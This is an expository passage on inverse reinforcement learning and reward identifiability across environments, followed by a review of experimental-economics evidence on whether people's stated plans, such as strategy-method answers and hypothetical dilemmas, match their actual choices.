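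Now suppose Tom is offered a contract with a 50% chance of ending before each new period, so that $\gamma = 0.5$. Under Reward B, the expected payments are only $0.5/(1-0.5) = 1$, so the course is worth $-9 + 1 = -8$ and he takes it with probability $1/(1+e^8)$, or about 0.03%. Under Reward A, the probability that he takes it is still 50%.

| $p$ | Immediate reward of the course | Later reward per period | Takes it, long contract | Takes it, short contract |
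|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 50% | 88% |
| 0 (Reward A) | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | −2.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 (Reward B) | −9 | 1 | 50% | 0.03% |

If all of Tom's contracts have been long, we can't tell which row is his from any number of records. But he may well have a plan for a short contract, and we could tell from that. Let $d$ be the immediate reward of taking the course compared with skipping it, and $p$ the reward per period of being trained compared with being untrained. The log odds that Tom takes the course are $d + p\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. His record on long contracts gives $d + 9p = 0$. If he would take the course on a short contract 0.03% of the time, then $d + p = -8$, so $p = 1$ and $d = -9$. If he would take it half the time, $d$ and $p$ are both zero.

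These equations require a probability, though, and people seldom plan in probabilities. Tom is more likely to have simply decided not to take the course. If the learner treats this decision as a single choice, its probability is 50% under Reward A and 99.97% under Reward B, which only doubles the odds in favour of B. A plan to *take* the course would favour A by about 1,500 to 1. If the learner instead treats Tom's decision as a rule for every short contract, it might count the decision as ten refusals, which favour B by about 1,000 to 1. So how much a plan settles depends on the observation model as well as on the situation the plan covers.

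### What a second environment settles

Theorem 2 of Cao and colleagues generalises the short-contract example. It covers two people who have the same reward function but face different discount factors or transitions, as well as one person in two environments. If the environments differ enough, either no reward function fits both sets of choices, or the choices determine the reward function up to an added constant. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change anyone's choices.

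The condition for "enough" follows from the first theorem. In one environment, a learner can add $w(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,w(s')$ to the reward, for any function $w$ of the state, and the behaviour there will stay the same. In the other environment, with discount factor $\tilde\gamma$ and transitions $\tilde T$, the same holds for additions built from some function $\tilde w$. A change to the reward would go unnoticed in both only if it had both forms at once:

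$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s') \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

Cao and colleagues call the two environments value-distinguishing if this equation forces $w$ or $\tilde w$ to be constant. The change is then also a constant, so choices in the two environments leave only an added constant undetermined.

Tom's two contracts don't meet this condition. They determine $d$ and $p$, which are differences between rewards, but not all the reward levels. A learner could add 5 to both of his options at the start, or 5 to every period afterwards whether he is trained or not, and his choices would stay the same on contracts of any length. The learner therefore doesn't need the levels to predict those choices. With $\gamma = 0.7$, for instance, Reward B makes the course worth $-9 + 0.7/0.3 \approx -6.7$, so Tom takes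 it about 0.13% of the time. But if an employer let him put off the decision, staying undecided would become a new option, and the learner would not know how he values it.

It is hard to check directly whether two environments are value-distinguishing. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the condition into a calculation. For each action $a$, let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let $I$ be the identity matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

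$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2n - 1.$$

The rank is the number of independent equations that the two sets of choices provide. There are $2n$ unknowns, one value for each state in each environment, but a rank of $2n-1$ is enough because the remaining unknown is the harmless constant. If the environments differ only in their discount factor, it is enough to list, for each state, how the destinations of the actions differ, and check that these lists have rank $n-1$. Tom's problem has three states, so the rank would have to be 2, but it is 1 because his actions lead to different places only from the undecided state.

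Environments without much structure tend to pass. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 pairs at random, with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair had the required rank of 35. A grid of 100 squares also passed when the share of random movement fell from 40% to 20%, or when only the discount factor changed. But no number of environments is enough if part of the state, such as the weather or the stock market, changes regardless of what anyone does. Ana may hate to see her colleagues short of money, but if nothing she does affects how often it happens, her choices won't show it, however many offices a learner watches her in. The learner could still find out from her plan, by asking what she would give up to prevent it if she could. No learner could observe her making that choice, because nobody has that power over events.

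A learner often needs less than the full reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward fitting the behaviour observed in two environments will yield an optimal policy in a third exactly when observing someone in the third would reveal nothing new about the reward. In their grid world, where wind pushes the agent around, observers can never recover the full reward. But after they had observed four agents under different wind patterns, observing more revealed nothing new, and a policy trained on the inferred reward was optimal under new winds. In a model of a firm's investments, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to recover the full reward, but this was enough to predict the firm's behaviour when its productivity became much more volatile. When the researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they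 could recover the weights exactly. The most useful questions about people's plans are therefore those whose answers would change what the learner does next.

### Choosing which environments to observe

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner pick the environments. New environments can separate rewards that differ in substance but predict the same choices in every environment seen so far. Amin and Singh distinguish these from rewards that are just different notations for the same motives. Their agents always choose optimally, so multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them changes no choice in any environment, and is only a change of notation. In the model of Cao and colleagues, by contrast, the known value of $\lambda$ fixes the scale of the rewards.

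In one of their mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a certain square. It may care only about that square, or it may also like a second square, though less, and pass through it when doing so adds no steps. Moving the walls shows that the agent does like the second square. Moving them again shows how much, because the agent settles for the second square when its favourite is at least 11 steps away and the second is at most 4.

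A learner that can arrange any transitions it likes between $d$ states needs only on the order of $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ experiments to learn every reward to within $\varepsilon$. It first pairs off the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. Each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. Then, in every remaining state, the agent chooses between staying for good and a gamble between the worst state and the best. The learner tests all these states at once and adjusts the odds of each gamble after every experiment, each time halving its uncertainty about where each state lies on the scale from worst to best.

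Amin and Singh admit that nobody could rearrange a person's world like this, and they also study a learner limited to a fixed set of environments. But an interviewer can describe an imaginary world in a sentence. She can ask Tom whether he would keep his present job for good or take a 70% chance of his ideal job and a 30% chance of the worst one he can think of, and then change the odds. Amin and Singh's idealised experimenter is therefore much more relevant to plans than to behaviour.

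The method also assumes that the learner has something very close to a plan. To test every state at once, the learner has to know what the agent *would* do in each of them, including those it never enters. Amin and Singh call this observing the policy, and regard observing only the path the agent actually takes as more realistic. Cao and colleagues also need the whole policy, and justify this by supposing that the observer watches long enough to see every state many times. That is reasonable in a grid, but many states in a human life come up once or never, so even within a single environment a record of choices falls short of what the theorems require. A person's plans could fill some of the gaps.

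Recent experiments suggest how much it helps to observe choices in varied environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) generated sets of ten environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave learners 100 demonstrations by a simulated expert. They then tested the inferred rewards on 1,000 new environments and recorded the worst shortfall from the best achievable result. When all ten environments differed widely, the shortfall was 0.182 for a reward inferred from only one of them, 0.032 when the learner cycled through all ten, and 0.029 when it chose the most informative environment each time. When some environments resembled each other and others did not, the same three methods had shortfalls of 0.244, 0.196 and 0.126.

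Copying the expert's policy from a single environment gave shortfalls of 15.1 and 20.0, smaller than those from inferring a reward from a single environment. Russell argued for learning rewards on the grounds that they transfer where copied policies fail. In these tests, that advantage appeared only when the learner had seen the expert in several environments.

More demonstrations from the same environments can't make up for a lack of variety among those environments. Villin and colleagues prove a two-part upper bound on a learner's shortfall in a new environment. The first part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The second part, which reflects aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behaviour in any of the observed ones, stays the same. Observing an unvisited situation, or asking about it, could reduce this second part.

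The most informative environments to ask about are sometimes unnatural ones. In another test, with 100 mazes, the learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the other squares. Asking Tom what he would do if no course were available and no promotion possible might be just as useful for showing what he doesn't care about.

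### Comparing kinds of data

A learner might avoid the need for new environments by collecting a different kind of data in the old one. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) provide a way to compare data sources. They treat each source as a function that maps every possible reward to the data that reward would generate. One source is no more ambiguous than another if any two rewards that give the same data in the first also give the same data in the second. Rewards A and B lead Tom to the same choices on long contracts but to different choices once short contracts are included, so data on both kinds of contract is strictly less ambiguous than data on long contracts alone.

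So if one kind of data can be worked out from another, the data it is worked out from is no more ambiguous. A truthful plan for a range of environments includes what the person would do in each of them. It therefore rules out every reward that a full record of choices from any one of them would, and it rules out more if some environment in the range separates rewards that the record could not. Two sources can't be ranked this way when each rules out rewards that the other allows, but combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. Skalse and colleagues found, however, that within a fixed environment most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities, and they suggest using data from several environments.

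Comparisons are a partial exception. A rater comparing fragments of experience can compare a period spent trained with one spent untrained. If Tom did this many times, and the exponential model described his judgments, a learner could infer $p$ directly from how often he preferred each. The learner could then tell Reward A from Reward B without a short contract or a plan for one. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward of every transition that is possible in the environment. This result depends heavily on the raters' errors following the model, because the learner infers the size of a difference from how often raters err, and raters who never erred would reveal only an ordering.

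*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* similarly finds that even unlimited comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops from one environment leave the reward open if another environment allows contrasts that the first can't present. Comparisons narrow down the reward most when data is unlimited, but demonstrations do so when there are only five queries, because each one rules out many alternatives at once. In the paper's simulations, the learner did almost perfectly on new layouts after seeing demonstrations from an average of only four to six well-chosen ones. The teacher who chose them already knew the true reward, which an interviewer does not, so that number is a best case.

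Comparisons have the same limits as observed choices if they include only what can happen in one environment. If raters instead compare stories about imaginary environments, their comparisons cover the same situations as plans. The advantage of plans over choices comes from the situations covered, and people can be asked either "which of these would be better?" or "what would you do?" about those situations.

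Other environments are needed even more when rewards depend on how an action turns out. Suppose half of Ana's loans are repaid, and a loan is worth $x$ to her if it is repaid and $-x$ if it isn't. Lending then has an average reward of zero whatever $x$ is, so her record of lending gives no information about $x$. If her employer then introduces a guarantee that raises the share repaid to 90%, lending is worth $0.9x - 0.1x = 0.8x$ on average, which could be any number. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, for any true reward, there is another that fits the old environment exactly and gives any chosen average value to each action whose consequences have changed. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, and stays the same when the consequences change. Ana's plan for guaranteed loans would give the learner evidence about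 $x$ without that assumption.

### Acting on a reward that is still open

A machine may have to act in a new environment before anyone has settled these questions. Many methods pick one of the rewards that fit the observed choices. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) follow a common practice in economics and fix the reward of a reference action in every state. They tested their method on a simulator of sepsis treatment, where the reference action was giving no treatment. They inferred a reward under one set of clinical dynamics and applied it under another. When they estimated the reward and its consequences in the new setting jointly, instead of one after the other, one measure of error in the estimated values fell from 83.4 to 6.7. The loss from acting on the result hardly changed, from 0.171 to 0.168.

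Their paper is about estimation error, and they state that it does not resolve which reward is the right one. The reference action can settle that question by accident. Suppose a learner applies the same practice to Tom and sets the reward for doing nothing special to zero in every state. Being trained then yields no reward per period, so $p = 0$ and the learner ends up with Reward A. It will predict that Tom takes the course on half of his short contracts, even if Reward B is the true one and he would almost never do so. The convention is harmless for describing the long contracts, but it alone determines the prediction for the short ones.

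Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three options for a learner that can get no more data. It can pick any reward that fits the data, plan for the worst reward that fits, or average over all the rewards that fit. They favour averaging, but show that giving equal weight to every reward within fixed limits makes some behaviours more probable than others before the learner has seen any data. They propose weights that correct for this.

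How much this uncertainty matters depends on the machine's task. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) treats each piece of evidence as a restriction on the set of possible rewards. It measures the evidence by the largest loss that the remaining rewards could still cause in a given task, assuming the machine chooses as cautiously as it can. Suppose a machine must decide for Tom on a short contract, knowing only that $p$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. The course is worth $-9p + p = -8p$ to him, so either decision could be wrong by as much as 8. The machine's most cautious choice is to toss a coin, which limits the expected loss to 4.

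Now Tom mentions that he wouldn't take the course on a short contract. If the machine treats this as a firm preference, it can rule out all negative values of $p$. $p$ could still be 0.1 or 1, but skipping the course is now right in every remaining case, so the possible loss falls from 4 to zero. The statement settles this decision even though it was weak evidence for distinguishing Reward A from Reward B.

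### Plans as choices from environments nobody visited

Suppose that Tom's plans all stem from one reward function, that he reports them truthfully, and that he would act on them. Whether he would act on them is a separate, empirical question. Under these assumptions, his plan for an environment contains exactly what an observer would learn by watching him there, and every theorem above applies to it without change. His plan for a short contract gives an observer the same information as a file of short contracts. Choices could also have revealed whatever plans reveal about the reward, if somebody had been able to build the environments and put Tom in them. Plans therefore help identify a reward only by covering more environments.

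That gain can still be large, because many environments are rare, are too dangerous or expensive to try, or require powers that nobody has. But the theorems compare environments in which the reward stays the same, so Tom's plans have to be plans for himself. A learner that combined his record with a hypothetical plan for being his sister, who enjoys evening classes, would be mixing two reward functions.

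Plans may also not come from any single reward function, which is why the second theorem allows for there being no common reward. Suppose Tom takes the course half the time on long contracts, would almost never take it on short ones, and firmly plans to take it on a contract of middling length with $\gamma = 0.75$. The expected number of later periods is 9 on the long contract, 1 on the short one and 3 on the middling one. The log odds of taking the course, $d + p\,\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, are linear in this number. No straight line can be far below zero at 1, above zero at 3 and exactly zero at 9, so the model can't fit Tom's plans. With only two contract lengths, some pair of $d$ and $p$ will always fit, so a learner needs at least a third to test the model.

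Such a conflict doesn't necessarily mean that Tom is confused. Perhaps medium-length contracts tend to end just when rival employers are hiring, and he expects the training to impress them. The learner would then have misdescribed his situation by assuming that the course is worth nothing after the contract ends. His plans also pass Gibbard's test of consistency. A complete plan can contain all three, because they concern different situations and Tom could carry out each of them. Requiring plans to come from a single reward function is stricter than requiring them to fit into a single complete plan.

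A learner can avoid the conflict by making the length of the contract part of the state. A reward of 1 for each planned act then fits all three of Tom's plans, as it would fit any others. But this reward only restates the plans, so it gives no prediction for a contract of a fourth length. To make one, the learner has to assume that the course costs and pays the same on every contract, and Tom's three plans contradict that assumption given how the situation is described.

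## Do people's plans for situations they have not met match what they do in them?

Tom's plan for a short contract was as useful as a file of short contracts only if he would follow it. Economists have tested assumptions of this kind for decades, mostly because they wanted to know whether they could ask people in a laboratory for plans and analyse the answers as if they were choices.

### Asking for every answer in advance

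The standard test is the ultimatum game. A proposer receives $10 and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Under the *direct-response method*, the responder sees an offer and answers it, so an experimenter who sees someone refuse $2 doesn't learn whether that person would have accepted $3. Under the *strategy method*, the responder says in advance whether they would accept $0, $1, $2 and so on. Their answer for the amount the proposer actually offers then determines what both players get.

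Asking people in advance what they would do in a situation can produce far more data than waiting for them to meet it. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a game in which the first player could settle the outcome at once or pass the decision to a second player. Only 5 of 66 first players passed, so direct response would have produced five decisions by second players. Asking in advance produced 66.

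Reinhard Selten introduced the method in 1967. His participants first played the game, then wrote out a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on. Selten wanted people to think their decisions through, and he wanted some insight into how they reached them. Later experimenters have mostly dropped the practice and discussion, and simply ask participants what they would do in each situation.

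People have much more at stake in some answers than in others. A responder's answer to a $2 offer is binding, because the experimenter will carry it out for real money if that offer comes. In longer games, people may have to say what they would do at points that their own earlier choices rule out, where no answer can affect anyone's payment. Someone who answers a survey question about a runaway trolley also has nothing at stake. Researchers have tested binding answers most carefully, and good results for them may not hold for the other kinds.

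Ana can break her plan to lend nothing to her staff because nobody will hold her to it, but a responder can't break a binding answer because the experimenter acts on it. Most experiments therefore compare a group that plans with a group that chooses. They test whether planning and choosing lead to the same decisions on average, not whether people keep their plans.

### What the comparisons found

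Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons of the two methods. Sixteen found no difference, four found one, and nine gave mixed results. This is encouraging, but small experiments can easily miss real differences, so the null results are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. The methods can also produce similar averages even when individual behavior differs. In one market-entry game, the total number of entrants was nearly the same under both methods, but individuals followed different patterns.

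Experiments in which the same person plans and then chooses are more useful to a machine that has to learn Ana's plans in particular. Several in the survey let people revise a plan once they knew which situation they were in. Only 2 of 63 people changed their minds about insuring their winnings. In a trust game, where one player can give money to another in the hope of getting some back, 12 of 80 people paid a small fee to change how much they would return. Half of them raised the amount and half lowered it. Responders in a repeated ultimatum game revised their minimum acceptable offer 5.9% of the time, most often when the actual offer fell just short of it. Brandts and Charness point out that low revision rates may partly reflect a reluctance to change one's mind, but Ana would presumably be reluctant too.

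In one experiment, people departed from their plans more often when somebody else had suggested the plan. Participants wrote a strategy for a cooperation game and also played it. In the basic version, 3 of 31 choices departed from the player's own strategy. When the experimenters recommended a harsh strategy that answers any defection with defection, 8 of 30 did. Typically, people had written down the recommended strategy but then did not retaliate when it required them to.

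In the survey, plans and choices differ most consistently for punishment. Five studies measured punishment or the refusal of unequal offers, and in all five people were harsher when they responded to something that had actually happened than when they planned their response in advance.

| What the person could do | Direct response | Advance plan |
|---|---|---|
| Punish an unkind move that followed a deceptive message | 56% | 28% |
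| Punish an unkind move that followed an honest message | 27% | 12% |
| Punish a selfish move when punishment is cheap | 42% | 0% |
| Refuse an unequal offer | 44% | 30% |
| Refuse an offer of 3 out of 10 | just under 90% | just under 50% |

In the fifth study, cooperators imposed nearly twice as much punishment on defectors under direct response. If chance determined the direction, all five studies would agree in this way only once in 32 times. But Brandts and Charness noticed the pattern after collecting the studies, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests. They also found no clear difference in how often the methods disagreed between games likely to stir emotion and the handful that weren't. That comparison doesn't support the obvious explanation, that anger is hard to feel in advance.

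The number of situations people plan for may also matter. All four clear differences came from the 13 comparisons in which people planned for at most two. We might expect longer lists to produce more differences, since people can't imagine twenty offers as vividly as two. But the games with short lists may have differed in other ways. Three of the four clear differences came from games that involved punishment or trust between two people who played only once.

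### A dispute about refused offers

Refusing a low offer is a form of punishment, so the survey suggests that people refuse less often when they plan their responses than when they face an actual offer. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II*, found the reverse. In their meta-analysis of ultimatum games, responders accepted 20 percentage points more often when they answered an actual offer than when they planned their answers in advance. The gap was 22 points in their online experiment with 78 responders, after adjusting for the size of the offer, and 18 points in their larger laboratory experiment.

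The laboratory result depends heavily on that adjustment. Proposers offered slightly less when they knew that responders would answer directly, and Chen and Schonger note that a comparison using only one offer per pair would have given the opposite result. Their fitted lines might reconcile the conflicting results. Acceptance rose more than twice as steeply with the offer under direct response, and the two lines cross somewhat below an even split. For offers below that point, people refused more often when they faced the offer, as in the table above, while for higher offers they refused more often in their plans. But the online experiment does not fit this pattern, because plans there were much harsher than choices for low offers in particular.

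Both the survey and Chen and Schonger include games in which plans were less generous. In one trust game in the survey, people returned 12.6 units on average when they knew what the other player had sent and 7.4 when they planned for it. In Chen and Schonger, people who responded directly returned three times as much as people who planned. Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, likewise found that plans in a cooperation game were more selfish than people's ordinary choices would predict, given what they expected of others. The whole difference came from people who cooperate if others do but expected little cooperation. However, a different trust game in the survey showed almost no gap, with returns of 29.6% and 30.8%.

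The largest experiment so far found that planning responses in advance made little difference to what people seemed to want. *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026) reports on more than 8,000 participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. They played a simplified ultimatum game, a prisoner's dilemma in which one player cooperates or defects and the second then responds, or both. Planning did not change how often second players rewarded cooperation or refused unfair offers. But planners rewarded defection and refused *fair* offers less often, which the researchers interpret as making fewer mistakes.

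That interpretation is plausible for refusing a fair offer, which costs both players money for no obvious reason. It is less plausible for rewarding defection, because some people think they should return good for bad. Participants on Mechanical Turk also make an unusual number of mistakes that planning could remove. In *The Experimenters' Dilemma*, Gupta, Rigotti and Wilson (2021) ran a game in which the selfish choice was also the best for everyone. Noisy behaviour made up 60% of the observations on Mechanical Turk and 19% on Prolific, a rival service. Seeing all the possible situations side by side may help an inattentive person much more than an attentive one.

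### How planning changes the game

A person's plan can differ from their choice even when they plan carefully and sincerely. Chen and Schonger argue in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I* that committing to a plan in advance and choosing in the situation itself offer the same money but not necessarily the same satisfaction. Their example is an ultimatum game over 50 units in which the proposer can offer only 10 or 25. The responder takes pride in not settling for 10. This pride is worth $b$, between 0 and 10, and he loses it if he accepts the low offer or commits to accepting it.

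When he actually faces an offer of 10, accepting gives him 10 and refusing gives him only $b$, so he accepts. Now suppose he has to plan, and thinks the low offer has probability $p$. Planning to accept both offers is worth

$$10p + 25(1-p) = 25 - 15p.$$

Planning to refuse the low one gives him 25 if the high offer comes, nothing if the low offer comes, and his pride in either case:

$$25(1-p) + b = 25 - 25p + b.$$

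The second plan is better whenever $b > 10p$. With $b = 2$ and a 10% chance of a low offer, it is worth 24.5 and the first plan is worth 23.5. So he sincerely plans to refuse a low offer that he would accept if he got it, even though his values don't change. Refusing out of pride loses him 10 units once he has the low offer, but only 1 unit on average when he is planning.

The two methods are equivalent if players get the same satisfaction from each outcome however they arrive at it, or if the numbers representing their satisfaction differ only in scale and starting point. Self-image, duty and fear of disappointment can break that condition. Chen and Schonger compare planning to drafting a contract, where the parties consider every contingency beforehand and may feel differently about the one that occurs.

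This complicates the earlier claim that a plan is like a choice from an environment that nobody visited. Stating a plan is also an act in the person's current environment, and it can bring its own rewards. Because Tom likes to think of himself as someone who keeps learning, he might say that he would take the course on a short contract. A learner that ignores this will mistake the value he gets from saying so for the value of the course itself.

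Chen and Roel (2019; a different Chen) raised a similar possibility in *Strategy vs. Direct Response Method*, when they registered an experiment with the same basic design as the 2026 one. A selfish person might promise kindness in situations that seem unlikely to arise, making a good impression with little risk of having to follow through. Or people might be bad at thinking conditionally, so that someone who expects a partner to defect plans a grudging response even to cooperation. If experimenters lead people to expect defection, their planned responses to cooperation should be kinder under the first explanation and meaner under the second. The 2026 experiment also varied participants' expectations. Its overall result shows no sign of a large effect of either kind, though the two could partly cancel out.

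### Plans for points that one's own plan rules out

A complete plan in Gibbard's sense covers even situations that the planner's other decisions rule out. In the centipede game, for example, two players alternate, each choosing to "take" or "pass". Taking ends the game and gives the taker the larger share of a sum of money. Passing continues the game, and in most versions the sum grows, but the other player may take next. With six stages, each player has up to three turns. If Ann decides to take on her first turn, she will never reach her second or third, but a complete strategy must still include a choice for each.

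Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, had 192 people play six centipede games under three procedures. With direct response, players decided only when their turn came. With the reduced strategy method, each player picked one of four options: take on the first turn, the second or the third, or never take. With the full strategy method, each player had eight possible strategies, because they chose take or pass for all three turns at once, including turns that their own earlier answers ruled out.

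Standard game theory predicts the same behaviour with direct response, full strategies and reduced strategies. Hu and colleagues paired players' strategies as they had paired the players for direct response, then worked out where each game would have ended. The average ending was stage 3.859 for direct response, 3.861 for full strategies and 4.002 for reduced strategies. The delay with reduced strategies was small but statistically significant. Full strategies and direct response differed significantly in only one of the six games, in which players with full strategies stopped later.

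The researchers had predicted this pattern from a model in which some players choose at random and the rest respond to what they expect of others. A player who chooses at random between taking and passing will take on the first turn half the time. The same is true of a player who chooses at random among the eight full strategies, because four of them begin with "take". But only one of the four reduced strategies takes on the first turn, so choosing among those at random lowers the chance to a quarter. More thoughtful players who expect some randomness can then wait longer too. The model predicted the direction of the effect correctly but not the sizes. The delay was no larger in the three games where the model predicted a large one, and the model fitted better once Hu and colleagues also allowed for players who err more often when errors reduce their payoff only slightly.

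The practical lesson for anyone collecting plans is to ask "what would you do at this point?" for each point in turn, rather than offer a menu of whole plans. Brandts and Charness describe an ultimatum experiment with hypothetical offers in which the form of the question also mattered. The smallest amount people would accept out of $10 averaged $4.00 when they named it themselves and $2.33 when they went through specific offers one at a time.

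The close match between full strategies and direct play does not, however, show whether people would do what they say on turns their own strategies exclude. The first "take" ends the game, so the comparison leaves out whatever Ann says about her later turns. Direct play could check those answers only if she departed from her strategy. The answers also can't affect her earnings, so she can answer at random without losing money. An experimenter could change this by having a computer occasionally override a player's "take" and let the game continue, which would give Ann's second answer a small chance of affecting her earnings.

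Such answers may still be useful. Ana's plan rules out lending to any of her staff, but a machine that helps her may need to know what she would want if she had lent to one of them anyway. It should rely on that answer less than on her plan for the first request, which she can expect to face if she gets the job.

### Answers with nothing at stake

Most of what people say about their future conduct is not binding. Researchers who use surveys to value clean rivers or shorter journeys have the same problem, and call the resulting error *hypothetical bias*. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, a review by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, defines it as any deviation that arises because people chose in a hypothetical setting instead of a more realistic one. This definition covers errors in either direction, whereas earlier ones often assumed that people exaggerate. People often overstate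 what they would pay for something, but most travel studies find a *lower* value for saved time from surveys than from people's actual journeys. A learner therefore can't correct for the bias by adjusting every answer downward.

The review distinguishes five levels of realism. In a study of drivers' routes, these could be an online survey, a driving simulator with real tolls, real trips that the researchers ask for, routes that drivers report or knowingly record, and phone data from people going about their business. Of the comparisons the review covers, 39 checked survey answers against the second level, like the simulator, and only 7 against the last, like the phone data. So when researchers report a difference between stated and real choices, the "real" choices usually come from another experiment that involves some money.

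Haghani and colleagues conclude that remedies for the bias generally help, though not uniformly. Researchers can warn people about the bias, have them swear to answer honestly, remind them of their budget, give them time to think, or convince them that their answers will affect a decision. They can also ask people afterwards how certain they were and adjust the results accordingly. A machine asking Ana about loans could easily do several of these.

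Moral questions are harder to test, because researchers can't stage the usual dilemmas for real. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, staged a similar dilemma with mice. Each student entered a room where an electroshock machine was connected to two cages, one with five mice and the other with one. The student was told that the five mice would receive a painful but not lethal shock after 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

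Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did not press the button, while 34% of another 83 who only read a description said they would not press it. The difference is statistically significant, though the researchers did not assign students to the two groups at random. Students who faced the cages said afterwards that they had been, on average, 55% certain no shock would come, and 12 had been completely sure. Most had still felt very uncomfortable, and leaving out the sceptics did not change the results.

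All the students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas, most of them variants of the runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. Each extra point of approval for sacrificing one to save several, on a five-point scale, roughly doubled a student's odds of pressing the imaginary button (odds ratio 2.14). For the real button the ratio was 1.35, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect. But students who approved more strongly pressed the real button faster, and felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision.

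Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. Bialek (2019) disputed this, and Bostyn and Roets (2019) replied in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* that their test would almost certainly have detected an effect like the one for the imaginary button. However, the published estimates imply a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real button, which includes the imaginary button's ratio of 2.14, and a gap as large as the one between the two ratios could easily arise by chance. The timing also favoured the imaginary button, because those students faced it straight after the ten dilemmas, whereas the others came to the laboratory a week or two later.

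The experiment also lacks the comparison that matters most for learning plans, because no student said what they would do about the mice and then faced the real choice. The study shows that a group's imagined and real choices can differ, and that approval of sacrifice in trolley cases may be a poor guide to what someone does in the real mouse dilemma. It doesn't show how often people depart from a plan they made for the situation they are in. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of dilemma research, describes the evidence on predicting moral behaviour as mixed and adds that many studies measured the behaviour only once per person, which makes any real connection harder to detect.

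The direction of the error also varies here. Students who faced real mice were more willing to act for the greater good than students who imagined them. In *What we say and what we do*, an earlier experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues, people were more willing to harm someone for money when the money and the harm were real.

### When a plan can stand in for a choice

The experiments support using a stated plan in place of an unobserved choice when the question describes the specific situation, the person understands it, and the answer has consequences. They support it less when the choice would involve retaliation, or when a particular answer would make the person look good. Applying a plan to similar situations is also risky. *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Gächter, Lee and Sefton, 2022) varied the payoffs across eight versions of one game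 and found that few second players would return cooperation in all eight. Most changed their strategy when the payoffs changed.

People's plans probably match their actions better when they have experience of the situation. In Brandts and Charness's survey, three of the four clear differences between plans and actions came from games that people played only once, and Selten had his participants play before they planned. The survey's numbers are too small to prove that experience helps. If it does, that is a problem for value learning, because we should trust plans least for situations a person has never been in, which is where plans are most useful. Ana, for example, has granted and refused loans to colleagues, but never as somebody's boss.

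A learner can allow for unreliable plans in its observation model. If it treats Tom's plan to take the course on a short contract as if it were a choice he had made, the plan favours Reward A over Reward B by about 1,500 to 1. In one experiment in Brandts and Charness's survey, people wrote a strategy for selling an item and also made the decisions by hand, and the two agreed 91.8% of the time. Suppose Tom's plans are about as accurate, and he states the opposite of what he would do 8% of the time. Under Reward A he still says "take it" half the time. Under Reward B he says it about 8% of the time, almost always by error, so his statement favours Reward A by only about 6 to 1. That is still useful evidence, but he may repeat the error if asked again in the same words.

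This calculation treats the choice as the truth and the plan as a noisy report of it. That is reasonable for predicting what Tom will do, but not obviously right for finding out what he values. Chen and Schonger suggest testing plans against direct choices *if* direct choice is the gold standard, and it may well be for an economist who wants to forecast behaviour. Selten, however, had people plan because he thought they would choose more thoughtfully. If the 2026 experiment's interpretation is correct, the plans contained fewer mistakes than the choices, so a learner that corrected the plans to match behaviour would reintroduce mistakes.

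The large differences in punishment could support either side. Someone who plans to let a selfish move pass and then punishes it may have been carried away by anger, or may not have understood how much being cheated matters to them until it happened. The percentages would be the same either way. Even a single choice that everyone agrees was deliberate may not reveal the value behind it. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, object that researchers label the students who pressed the button "consequentialist", as though only a concern for outcomes could lead someone to press it. Some students might have pressed it for other reasons, and others might have pressed it by mistake.

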